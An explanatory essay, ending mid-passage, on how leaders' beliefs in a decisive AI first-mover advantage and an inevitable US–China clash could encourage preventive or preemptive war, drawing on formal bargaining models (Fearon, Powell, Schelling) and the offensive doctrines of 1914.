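# How Beliefs in First-Mover Advantage and Inevitable Conflict Affect the Risk of War over AI

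## The two beliefs and why they matter in a crisis

Two beliefs about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) affect the risk of war between great powers. One is that the first state to build a powerful enough AI system will dominate all the others. The other is that the leading powers, usually taken to be the United States and China, will clash whatever anyone does. A leader who holds these beliefs, even mistakenly, has reason to attack earlier than one who does not. Political scientists have therefore studied older versions of both for decades, mostly in connection with the First World War and nuclear weapons.

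*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, one of which it calls the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. A small lead would then widen until no rival could catch up, and the leader would use its advantage to build weapons that neutralise opponents cheaply. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, treats that expectation as a security problem in its own right because it drives states into an all-out race.

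### The technology and the two rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A single AGI system could, for example, keep a company's accounts, write its software and argue its case in court. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could design in a week a missile defence that human engineers had failed to design in fifty years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the gap between superintelligence and people might be as wide as the one between people and fieldmice.

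A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 fell short of this, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or building its own bomb.

By late 2026 many experts expected AGI within a decade, and a few thought it had already arrived. Rendall and colleagues, who report these views, note that AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building new AI systems, which is arguably an early stage of the feedback that the dominance doctrine predicts. In 2025 Amadori and colleagues had already cited evidence of fast progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that the length of the tasks those systems could complete on their own was doubling every seven months.

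The question is mainly about the United States and China because they lead AI development, both have nuclear weapons, and they were rivals before AI mattered. Taiwan, which China claims, also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But the two governments need not hold the same beliefs. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to follow closely, let the Americans reach AGI first, and then put the technology to better use (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). A Chinese government with that plan would have little reason to attack American laboratories but good reason to spy on them.

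### Building first and striking first

Writers on war and writers on AI use the phrase "first-mover advantage" to mean different things. Frelinger and Mueller use it for the gain from reaching AGI before anyone else. Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses it in his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War* for the gain to the side that mobilises or strikes first. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, add a third sense, the gain from committing first in a negotiation, as when a country sends soldiers into disputed territory and leaves its opponent to choose between fighting and giving way. It is clearer to use "first-mover advantage" for the gain from being first to build or adopt a technology, and "first-strike advantage" for the gain from attacking or mobilising before the other side.

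A country can gain an advantage from attacking first without having built the weapon first, or the reverse. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in a morning by attacking while the planes were on the ground. Israel gained nothing from building first, since neither country had invented the jet aircraft. The United States did build the atomic bomb first, but during its monopoly it had no need to hurry a strike to avoid a nuclear one, because the Soviet Union had no bomb.

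The pressures also differ in timing. A government that believes in a large first-mover advantage will race by spending more, guarding its secrets and perhaps cutting corners on safety. If it thinks it is losing, it may consider slowing its rival by force, for instance by sabotaging data centres or bombing chip factories. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, adds that a state that had already reached AGI might attack to keep its lead. None of this requires a crisis, and the pressure builds over months or years. A government that believes in a large first-strike advantage may feel no urgency until a crisis, when it has hours or days to decide and suspects that the other side is about to strike.

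A belief in the advantage of building AI first can, however, lead to a belief in the advantage of striking first, because AI might threaten a state's secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate even after an enemy has attacked them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones with AI could track mobile missile launchers on land, and how networks of sensors in narrow seas could detect missile submarines as they pass. A state that lost confidence in its ability to retaliate might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could give anyone confidence in a disarming strike against well-arranged nuclear forces. But governments may not share his doubt, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states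 quick to fire.

### Preemptive attack, preventive attack and crisis stability

A state makes a preemptive attack when it thinks the enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. Israel's attack in 1967 is the usual example. A state makes a preventive attack when it expects its rival to be stronger later, perhaps years later, and would rather fight now. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard case. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but Israeli leaders preferred to act before it could build one.

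People often confuse preemptive and preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "pre-emptive war" in the period before one state develops superintelligence. By the standard definitions, such a war would be preventive. The difference matters because the remedies differ. Hotlines and well-protected missiles can calm a government that fears an imminent attack, but they do little for one that fears being helpless years from now.

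A window is a period in which a state expects to do better by fighting than it would later. A commitment problem arises when a growing state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. If China reached AGI and promised to leave its neighbours alone, nothing would force it to keep the promise once they could no longer resist. The same is true of an American promise to China. Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* that windows also do harm short of attack. Declining states rush their diplomacy and make mistakes, or they give up on it because they expect the other side to break any agreement.

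Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis sees a reason to attack before the other. Two countries whose missiles are on submarines at sea come close to it, since neither could disarm the other by shooting first. Crisis stability is weaker when both countries keep all their bombers on a few open airfields, where a first strike could destroy them. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, calls a nuclear crisis stable when neither country "has or perceives" a reason to fire its nuclear weapons early out of fear that its opponent will soon fire. This definition includes beliefs as well as actual incentives. Cold War analysts modeled missile accuracy and silo hardness because they could measure them, and Acton faults the analysts for leaving out emotion, bad advice and misperception, which they could not measure.

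Some strategists reject the idea of strategic stability, arguing that states go to war over politics and not because their missiles are badly arranged. Acton accepts that premise but replies, following Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two of the main theorists of nuclear strategy, that instability is dangerous only once relations are already very bad. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* goes further, arguing that the early stability theorists read history too simply and never agreed on what "stability" meant. Both criticisms are reasons for caution when applying the idea to AI. A belief about AI is unlikely to start a war between countries with no other quarrel, but the United States and China have several.

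### Inevitable war and an unstoppable race

"Inevitable" also covers two separate claims. The first is that war is coming. People often use Graham Allison's phrase "Thucydides Trap" as shorthand for this, although it refers only to the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The second is that nobody can stop the AI race, because any country that slowed down would lose its place. Someone can believe one claim without the other. An American admiral might expect a war over Taiwan and think AI has little to do with it. The head of an AI company might think that nothing can halt AI development and expect only commercial competition.

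Belief in an inevitable war directly affects the decision to attack because it removes the strongest argument against starting a war, which is that the war might otherwise never happen. A leader who holds this belief only has to decide when to fight. Rousseau made this point in the eighteenth century. In a passage that Baliga and Sjöström quote, he describes a man with no guarantee of avoiding war as "anxious to begin it at the moment which suits his own interest".

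States that believe the AI race cannot be stopped see no use in negotiating limits, so each builds as fast as it can. This belief alone is not a reason to attack, and the United States and the Soviet Union built up their nuclear arsenals for decades without fighting each other directly. It is more dangerous when combined with the belief that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. A losing state that holds both beliefs will think it must either submit or try to disable its rival's programme.

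The claim that unrestrained competition is inevitable has some support. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control suits AI badly, because the same systems often serve civilian and military purposes and inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. But they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, so they do not think such competition is inevitable. Believing either claim of inevitability can also help make it true. Rendall and colleagues want Washington to avoid provoking a race that Beijing has not clearly joined.

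### How a false belief can cause a real war

Leaders act on what they expect, so these beliefs can lead a government to attack even if they are false. Suppose a government rates the harm from war today at 50 and the harm from war in five years, after its rival has AGI, at 80. If it thinks the later war has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the expected harm from waiting is 40, so it waits. It attacks only if it puts that chance above 62.5 per cent, which is 50 divided by 80. If its advisers persuade it that a rival with AGI would be nearly unbeatable, and it raises the 80 to 200, it attacks at any chance above 25 per cent. If they instead persuade it that war is certain, it attacks if it rates the harm from the later war at anything above 50. This calculation omits other factors, such as the chance that the strike fails or that a rival with AGI could get its way without fighting.

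The other side sees the preparations but not the reasons for them, and reacts to what it sees. This is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. Schelling's example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could compound even between two rational players who each take the other's fear into account.

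Acton gives two cases in which fear of a first strike led a country to alert or deploy nuclear forces. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack, which never came. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. Although examining a plan is far from deciding to use it, the news seems to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba. The resulting crisis was among the most dangerous of the Cold War.

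Van Evera makes the broadest historical claim, arguing that real first-strike advantages and windows are rare, that leaders often believe in them anyway, and that these false beliefs have caused far more wars than real advantages and windows have. He traces some seven major wars since 1740 to real or perceived gains from moving first, and nine since 1756 to real or imagined windows, though he hedges these counts with "plausibly" and "arguably". The counts also leave out crises in which leaders held the same beliefs but did not fight, so they cannot show how likely such a belief is to lead to war.

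It is easier for a government to be wrong about a rival's AI than about its missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise, so two governments looking at the same systems may disagree about who is ahead. Yet false beliefs can also keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues think that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war over it less likely. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looks like harmless research, though they allow that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

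### The kinds of evidence

No single body of evidence can show how much these beliefs raise the risk of war. Eight are available, and their weaknesses differ.

- Formal models of bargaining and war work out exactly when a rational government would attack early. They cannot show how often real governments are in that position.
- The archives on 1914, when European general staffs overrated the attack and pressed their governments to mobilise, let historians follow a belief into a decision almost hour by hour. It is one case, from before nuclear weapons.
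- Comparisons across many rivalries, and across past strikes on nuclear programmes, give rough frequencies. The results depend heavily on which cases a researcher counts.
- Analyses of attacks on AI programmes, RAND's work on preventive attack among them, ask whether sabotage or bombing would achieve anything. They rest on scenarios.
- Speeches and surveys record what leaders, advisers and the public profess. A leader may talk up a race to win a budget or frighten a rival.
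- War games and survey experiments can change one belief and hold everything else still, which history never does. The players risk nothing.
- Measurements of AI leads show how far ahead one country's systems are and for how long. They say much less about what a government could do with the lead.
- Past cases in which leaders changed their minds show what kinds of evidence moved them, though there are few such cases and the leaders' own explanations are often self-serving.

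## What formal theory says about striking early

A government choosing between war now and the risk of war later has to estimate its chances of winning each war and how much it would value a lasting peace. Formal models simplify this choice and assign numbers to the odds and payoffs, so a reader can change one belief, hold the others fixed, and find the point at which attacking becomes the better option.

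### Attacking now or waiting

Take a government that expects a rival to overtake it. Winning everything in dispute is worth 1 to this government, and losing everything is worth 0. Five numbers then describe its choice:

- p1 is its chance of winning a war now.
- p2 is its chance of winning a war later.
- c is the cost of war, on the same scale, so a cost of 0.2 is as bad as giving up a fifth of the prize.
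- s is the value of a lasting peace.
- q is the probability, in the government's own view, that war will come anyway if it waits.

Attacking now is worth p1 − c. Waiting leads to a later war worth p2 − c with probability q, and to a peace worth s with probability 1 − q, so waiting is worth q(p2 − c) + (1 − q)s. The two options are equal when

q = (s − p1 + c) / (s − p2 + c)

and the government does better by attacking if its q is higher than this threshold. The formula is only an illustration. It condenses ideas that Levy, in *Preventive War*, sets out in words and that Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives from a fuller model of bargaining.

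| Case | p1 | p2 | c | s | Attack if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Costlier war | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| No decline | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Steeper decline | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Worse peace | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0% |

In the starting case, attacking now is worth 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. The threshold is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 25 per cent, and at that belief waiting is also worth 0.4 (a quarter of 0.1 plus three quarters of 0.5). A leader who puts the chance of a later war at one in three would therefore do better to attack at once, even though he thinks peace would probably last.

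Raising the cost of war to 1, as much as the whole prize, moves the threshold to 75 per cent. Removing the decline moves it to 100 per cent. A leader who is certain that war is coming, but expects to be just as strong in ten years, gains nothing by attacking early. Belief in inevitable war becomes dangerous when the leader also expects to grow weaker.

When q is 1, the cost of war also drops out of the comparison, because the government expects to bear it either way. If c were 10, ten times the value of everything in dispute, the threshold would be 97 per cent, and almost anyone who saw some hope of peace would wait. But a leader who saw no hope would attack as readily as if c were small. This assumes that the later war would cost the same as the earlier one.

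Belief in a large first-mover advantage in AI can lower two terms in the formula, p2 and s. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage will set p2 near 0, which lowers the threshold to 14 per cent. It may also value peace less, because it would be living under a much stronger neighbour. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold falls to zero. If s falls further, the government prefers to attack even if it is sure that its rival never will.

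Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a rational state in decline starts a preventive war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained leverage over a country that relied on its oil.

Levy's historical cases fit the formula quite well. Israeli leaders had more reason to attack Egypt in 1956 because they thought a second round of war was inevitable (a high q) and had failed to get arms from France or the United States to offset Egypt's new Czech weapons (a low p2). British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains in relative power to be temporary, which Levy calls the critical reason for appeasement. He adds conditions that the formula leaves out. A declining state may find allies or build up its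 own forces, and a strike is worth less if the target can rebuild within a few years. Levy cannot think of any war for which the preventive motive alone was sufficient.

### Striking before the other side does

Preemption needs a different model, because the danger comes from what the rival may do in the next few hours. Schelling (1980) worked one out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Two countries each decide whether to strike. Continued peace is worth 1 to each. A country that strikes while the other waits gets h, and the country it hits gets −h. If both strike at once, each gets 0. Here h measures the first-strike advantage. As long as h is below 1, both countries prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack.

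Let r be the probability, in one country's view, that the other is about to strike. Waiting is worth 1 if the rival also waits and −h if it does not, so on average it is worth (1 − r) − rh. Striking is worth h if the rival waits and 0 if it does not, so on average it is worth (1 − r)h. Striking pays when

(1 − r)h > (1 − r) − rh

Adding rh to both sides turns this into h > 1 − r, which is the same as r > 1 − h.

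With a small first-strike advantage of 0.1, a country should strike only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will attack. The threshold falls to 50 per cent at an advantage of 0.5 and to 10 per cent at 0.9. At 1 or more, the country gains by striking no matter how peaceful it thinks its rival is.

The gain also depends on whether the surprise works. If h is 0.9 but a surprise attack succeeds only one time in three, and otherwise leads to an even fight worth 0, the effective advantage is 0.3 and the threshold rises from 10 to 70 per cent. Schelling concluded that a country can make itself safer by improving its enemy's alarm system, or by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, because an enemy who does not fear a surprise has less reason to shoot. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and who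 should each be willing to buy the other a padlock if he cannot afford one.

### How one side's fear raises the other's

Schelling had expected the fears on each side to multiply, as in his story of the householder and the burglar, but they did not when he assumed that both players choose rationally. Suppose h is 0.5, so that the threshold is 50 per cent, and both countries know that each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking through madness or error. Neither has a reason to strike, and each knows this about the other, so the chance that each attacks stays at 20 per cent. If one country's chance of attacking by error is instead 60 per cent, the other will strike in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, will strike too. The countries go straight from calm to war, with no gradual build-up of fear.

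The build-up appears once fear changes how likely a government is to attack by mistake. In Schelling's example, officers can set a warning system to treat doubtful signals as an attack, and risk launching at a flock of seagulls, or to require better evidence, and risk missing real bombers. A government that becomes more afraid will choose a more sensitive setting. This makes it more likely to attack by accident, which gives its rival reason to choose a more sensitive setting too.

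An invented example shows how this can grow. Suppose each country has a basic 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds to it half of whatever chance it sees of the other attacking. Each country's 5 points add 2.5 to the other's chance, which add 1.25 back, and so on until both settle at 10 per cent. If each adds four fifths instead of half, both settle at 25 per cent. If each adds the whole amount, the chances keep rising. With a first-strike advantage of 0.8, the threshold for attacking deliberately is 20 per cent, so the basic 5 per cent is too low to make either country attack deliberately, but 25 per cent is enough to make both do so.

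Both sides would gain from an agreement to use calmer settings. Schelling thought it would be hard to enforce, because the setting is largely a rule about how officers will judge future evidence, and the other side cannot inspect that rule.

Even without errors, each side's expectations can be enough to cause an attack. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes a game in which two players each get 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, he gets 40 and the friendly player gets 0. Each does best by being friendly unless he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will be aggressive. Two rational players can therefore remain aggressive indefinitely because each correctly expects the other to be. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two governments would fail to resolve this by talking if coordination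 were their only problem. Myerson is less hopeful, because neither player can do better by acting alone and someone with authority over both would have to change their expectations. No one has such authority over the great powers, although their leaders can talk to each other.

Preventive and preemptive fears can also reinforce each other. In the starting case above, a declining government that puts the chance of a later war at 20 per cent will wait. Suppose its rival hears generals in the declining country talk about acting before it is too late, and spreads out its missiles to protect them. The declining government takes this as preparation for war, raises its estimate to 30 per cent, and prefers to attack. The rival can foresee this, which raises its own r and may lead it to strike first. Levy notes that historians have studied states that consider preventive war much more than the rising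 states that fear it, so there is little evidence on how often rising states think of striking first. German leaders before 1914 did fear that Britain would seize their fleet as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807.

### Why rational governments could bargain instead

Both models leave out a third option, making a deal. War destroys things, so there should be some division of the stakes that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon asks what could stop two rational governments from agreeing on such a deal, and he finds two convincing answers.

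One cause of war is private information that governments have reason to lie about. If each player is sure that he would win the fight, each expects $80 from it, and no split of $100 satisfies both. They could avoid this by telling each other the truth about their strength, but each gains by exaggerating, so neither believes the other. Sometimes revealing the truth would hurt a government even if it were believed. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Russians badly underrated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them by explaining how it expected to win, because doing so would have made winning harder.

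War can also result from a commitment problem, which first-strike advantages can cause. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

In the $100 game, if each player wins 60 per cent of the time when he attacks first and 40 per cent when the other does, attacking first is worth $40. Each must get at least that much to keep the peace, so acceptable splits run only from $40 to $60. If the odds are 70 and 30 per cent, each player needs $50 and the range shrinks to nothing. In general, the range disappears when the gap between the odds of winning by striking first and by striking second is as large as the two sides' combined costs of war.

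Fearon doubts that this extreme case happens often. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the gain from striking first, they did not reason that one side would always want to attack regardless of any diplomatic agreement, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other problems worse by leaving less room for compromise. He considers preventive motives more common and more important than preemptive ones, and cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

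### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

Powell shows that preventive and preemptive wars share a cause: one side is about to lose power, and the other cannot credibly promise to make up for the loss. In a preventive war, the shift in power comes from growth in a rival's economy or army. In a preemptive war, it comes from continuing to negotiate, which gives the opponent the chance to strike first. In Powell's model, governments fight when power shifts in one step by more than both sides together would save by keeping the peace.

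His condition is easy to calculate for governments that care about the future nearly as much as the present. If war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute, a declining state fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points (0.2 divided by 0.8). The same threshold applies to the gap between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second. If war destroys half of what is in dispute, the declining state's chance of winning would have to fall by more than 100 points, which is impossible. A preventive war is therefore rational only if a state believes that it is declining and that fighting would destroy fairly little. A covert attack on a data centre might be limited enough if the attacker expected no escalation, but a nuclear exchange would not.

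Powell's result also bears on the claim that war is inevitable. The threshold formula took q, the probability of war, as given, as if a government could know that war was 30 per cent likely. In Fearon's and Powell's models, war comes later only if some state will then prefer it to every deal on offer. Fearon asks why a declining state should expect an attack at all, when both sides will still have a bargain that they prefer to war. Anyone who says that war between the United States and China is inevitable therefore needs to explain what will prevent that bargain. One possible answer is the commitment problem that a rival with superintelligence would pose.

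States can partly reduce the risk of preventive war. A rising state may avoid attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon gives the example of classical European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. A declining state can test its rival's intentions. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, it does this through limited containment short of war. A hostile rival then has less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. Preventive war is rational in this model only when the declining state knows that the rival's goals are incompatible with its own. The paper therefore suggests that a leader who assumes hostility from the start gives up information that could have kept the peace.

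More information does not always make war less likely, though. Powell notes that the British government became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler in 1939. He also describes how a state might go to war even if it does not expect defeat, because deterrence costs too much. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that it might have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. A government facing an endless and expensive AI race could reason the same way.

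### Offence, defence and the security dilemma

The size of the first-strike advantage depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending, which strategists call the offence-defence balance. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is mild when defence has the advantage and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A country can then protect itself with fortresses, which cannot be used to invade anyone. The dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage and the same weapons serve both purposes, because even a peaceful country must then arm in a way that frightens its neighbours. The same AI system can fairly often be used for both attack and defence. Software that finds flaws in computer networks, for example, can help to repair them or to break in.

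Fearon accepts that the dilemma can drive arms races, but says it does not explain war without a reason why the frightened states cannot make a deal. He also shows that "offensive advantage" can mean at least three things in a model, with different results. If attackers have better odds of winning, the states face the gunslingers' commitment problem. If attacking is only cheaper than defending, there is less room for a deal but no commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely, cautious governments may become less willing to fight, because they care most about survival.

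The balance is hard to measure because the models require a country's odds of winning the same war if it strikes first and if it strikes second, and only one of these ever happens. The odds also depend on geography, tactics and training as well as on the weapons. Levy adds that power has several dimensions. In the mid-1930s France most feared the growth of the German army, while Britain worried about German aircraft, so the two governments would have measured the same rival differently. A single number for "the offence-defence balance in AI" would leave out even more, since AI may affect cyberattacks, missile defence and the search for submarines in different directions. However, historians can use letters and war plans to estimate the odds leaders believed they faced more easily than they can estimate the true odds.

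### Power shifts that a rival may be hiding

Fearon's model of preventive war assumes that the rising state's power grows regardless of what that state chooses. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons, which changes the result. If everyone can see the decision, peace prevails, because a state that knows it would be attacked for starting a programme does not start one.

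The trouble begins when a state can hide a programme, because it may then hope to finish it in secret and present its rivals with the result. Knowing this, its rivals may attack on suspicion. Suppose that a finished programme would leave a rival 0.3 worse off on the scale used above, and that a strike to prevent it would leave the rival 0.1 worse off. The rival then gains by striking whenever it thinks the chance that a programme exists is above one-third, so it will sometimes attack a country that has none.

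AI seems to belong with the hidden cases, since it is harder to observe than missiles. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, inspections would discourage secret bids for dominance and protect countries that are not making one. But transparency brings peace in their model because everyone believes that a visible bid would provoke an attack. If China thought that no American president would risk nuclear war to stop an AI project, or the United States thought the same of China's leaders, openness alone would not deter that country's project.

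### Whether leaders reason like this

Defenders of these models claim that leaders respond to roughly the same considerations in roughly the same direction, not that they solve equations before going to war. Some evidence counts against even that. If governments learned about each other's strength as rational bargainers do, an opponent's tough stand would make them less confident of victory. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in any international crisis where leaders reasoned this way, although they very often revise their view of how willing the opponent is to fight.

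Schub's *Are You Certain?* finds that leaders and their advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is, which can make war more likely. The error is most common when the people making the estimates do not include the officials who run the country's diplomacy, and when the leader has no combat experience. If the evidence supports only a range of 10 to 50 per cent for q in the threshold formula, an adviser who reports "40 to 50 per cent" pushes the government well over the 25 per cent threshold without any new evidence.

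Leaders may also weigh risks differently than the models assume. Most of these models assume that governments dislike gambling or are indifferent to it. Levy cites psychological research in which people take larger risks when every option looks like a loss, and he gives Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an example. This would make a declining state more willing to attack. Democratic politics may have the opposite effect, since an elected leader suffers the political damage from a war fought now and can leave the consequences of delay to a successor.

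The models also usually treat each country as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes this assumption in one case and finds that a ruling faction may choose war over a deal that would be better for the country, if winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power. A belief in inevitable conflict could be useful to such a faction whether or not any of its members held it.

### What a model can and cannot establish

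The models are most useful for testing arguments. Their conclusions follow from their assumptions, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong.

Formal models explain particular wars less well than they explain war in general. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon concedes part of this, noting that governments always have secrets and never have a world police force, so neither fact can explain why one dispute led to war and another did not. Only quantities that vary between disputes can, such as the size of a power shift or the cost of fighting.

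Those quantities are also the hardest to know. In the preventive model, lowering the value of peace from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced the threshold from 25 per cent to zero. Nobody can measure the value of peace with a more powerful China, or a more powerful United States, that precisely. A leader who talks as though the answer were obvious is relying on a belief about that value, which is an input to the model and can't be derived from it.

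## The offensive doctrines of 1914

In a formal model, the modeller chooses a number to represent a leader's beliefs about striking early, but historians of the First World War can find many of the leaders' actual beliefs in documents. After 1918 the governments involved published thousands of telegrams and memoranda, largely to show that another country had started the war, and researchers have since added more from the archives.

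Political scientists went back to these documents in the 1980s, when they worried that new American and Soviet missiles might make a nuclear first strike look worthwhile. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) argued that European soldiers, politicians and newspapers before 1914 had shared a faith in attack that the weapons of their day did not justify, and that this faith was a principal cause of the war.

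### What the staffs and cabinets believed

By 1914 a defending army had repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire, and it could bring up reserves by train while the attackers advanced on foot. Yet France, Germany and Russia all planned to open a war by attacking. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, declared in 1912 that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". His war plan, Plan XVII, dealt mainly with assembling the troops, and he later said that his only fixed idea of what to do next was to attack with all his forces.

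Germany expected to fight France in the west and Russia in the east at the same time. The Schlieffen Plan, which Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, completed by 1905, relied on Russia needing about two months to deploy fully. Most of the German army would cross Belgium and northern France in three or four weeks, surround Paris, and then move east by train. The planners knew that supplies might not keep up, that invading neutral Belgium might bring in new enemies, and that the French could use their railways to block the advance. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, notes that these worries appear in early drafts of the plan and disappear from later ones, although nobody had resolved them.

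Many high-ranking Germans also talked as if the war would be short. The Kaiser told departing troops in August 1914 that they would be home before the leaves fell. The Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks, and one general allowed two weeks to beat France before the army turned to Russia and then the Balkans.

German leaders were much less confident about the longer term. Russia's "Great Programme" of 1913–14 was to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years. Russia was also using French loans to improve the railways that carried its troops west, which would shorten the delay in Russian mobilisation on which the Schlieffen Plan depended. *The Lessons of 1914 for East Asia Today* (Chong and Hall, 2014) puts the Russian army at 1.5 million men in 1914, already twice the size of Germany's. The German chancellor, Theobald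 von Bethmann Hollweg, wondered aloud whether to plant new trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years.

Helmuth von Moltke, who succeeded Schlieffen as chief of staff, told the Kaiser at a meeting on 8 December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". The navy was not ready, so the Kaiser reluctantly agreed to wait. In May 1914 Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and asked him to provoke a war before then. Jagow wrote this account after the war, when Moltke was dead and German officials had good reason to blame someone else. But Moltke made similar remarks to his Austrian counterpart that month.

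In the preventive model's terms, Moltke thought a later war was nearly certain and expected his odds of winning it to collapse by about 1917. The government may not have agreed with him in 1912. The German historian Fritz Fischer claimed that Bethmann Hollweg came to agree after the December meeting and wanted to prepare the public for a great war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg checked Fischer's evidence in the forum *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). The memorandum Fischer cited shows Bethmann Hollweg calling the army's and navy's new proposals unfeasible at first glance and forbidding any press campaign for them.

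By July 1914 the chancellor had moved closer to the generals' view. He admitted during the war that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and recalled the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later.

### From the belief to the war

Van Evera argues that believing attackers usually win is dangerous in several ways. One is that governments worry about every small advantage in numbers, because they expect a slightly larger army to be able to take a great deal of ground.

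The speed of mobilisation was one such worry. To mobilise, a country called up its reservists, equipped them and sent them by train to the frontier, which multiplied the size of its army in about two weeks. If attack is strong, a country that starts three days late may lose a province before its army is ready, but a strong defence lets the troops already at the border hold until the rest arrive.

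When states believe that attacking is easy, slow changes in power also matter more, which widens windows of opportunity and vulnerability. A larger Russian army could threaten Germany's survival only if it could break through German defences. Germany's own army increase after 1912, which Bethmann Hollweg presented as the best guarantee of peace, prompted larger increases in Russia and France, and these helped create the window that alarmed Berlin.

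Secrecy about the German war plan also made the crisis harder to contain. The plan required the army to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège, a railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare its defence or blow up its bridges and tunnels. German troops therefore had to cross the border almost as soon as Germany mobilised. The General Staff hid this so well that Bethmann Hollweg did not know, and possibly the Kaiser did not either. The British were also unaware, and treated mobilisation as a precaution that left time for talks. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, did little to stop Russian or French mobilisation because, as he later wrote, he had not thought it unreasonable.

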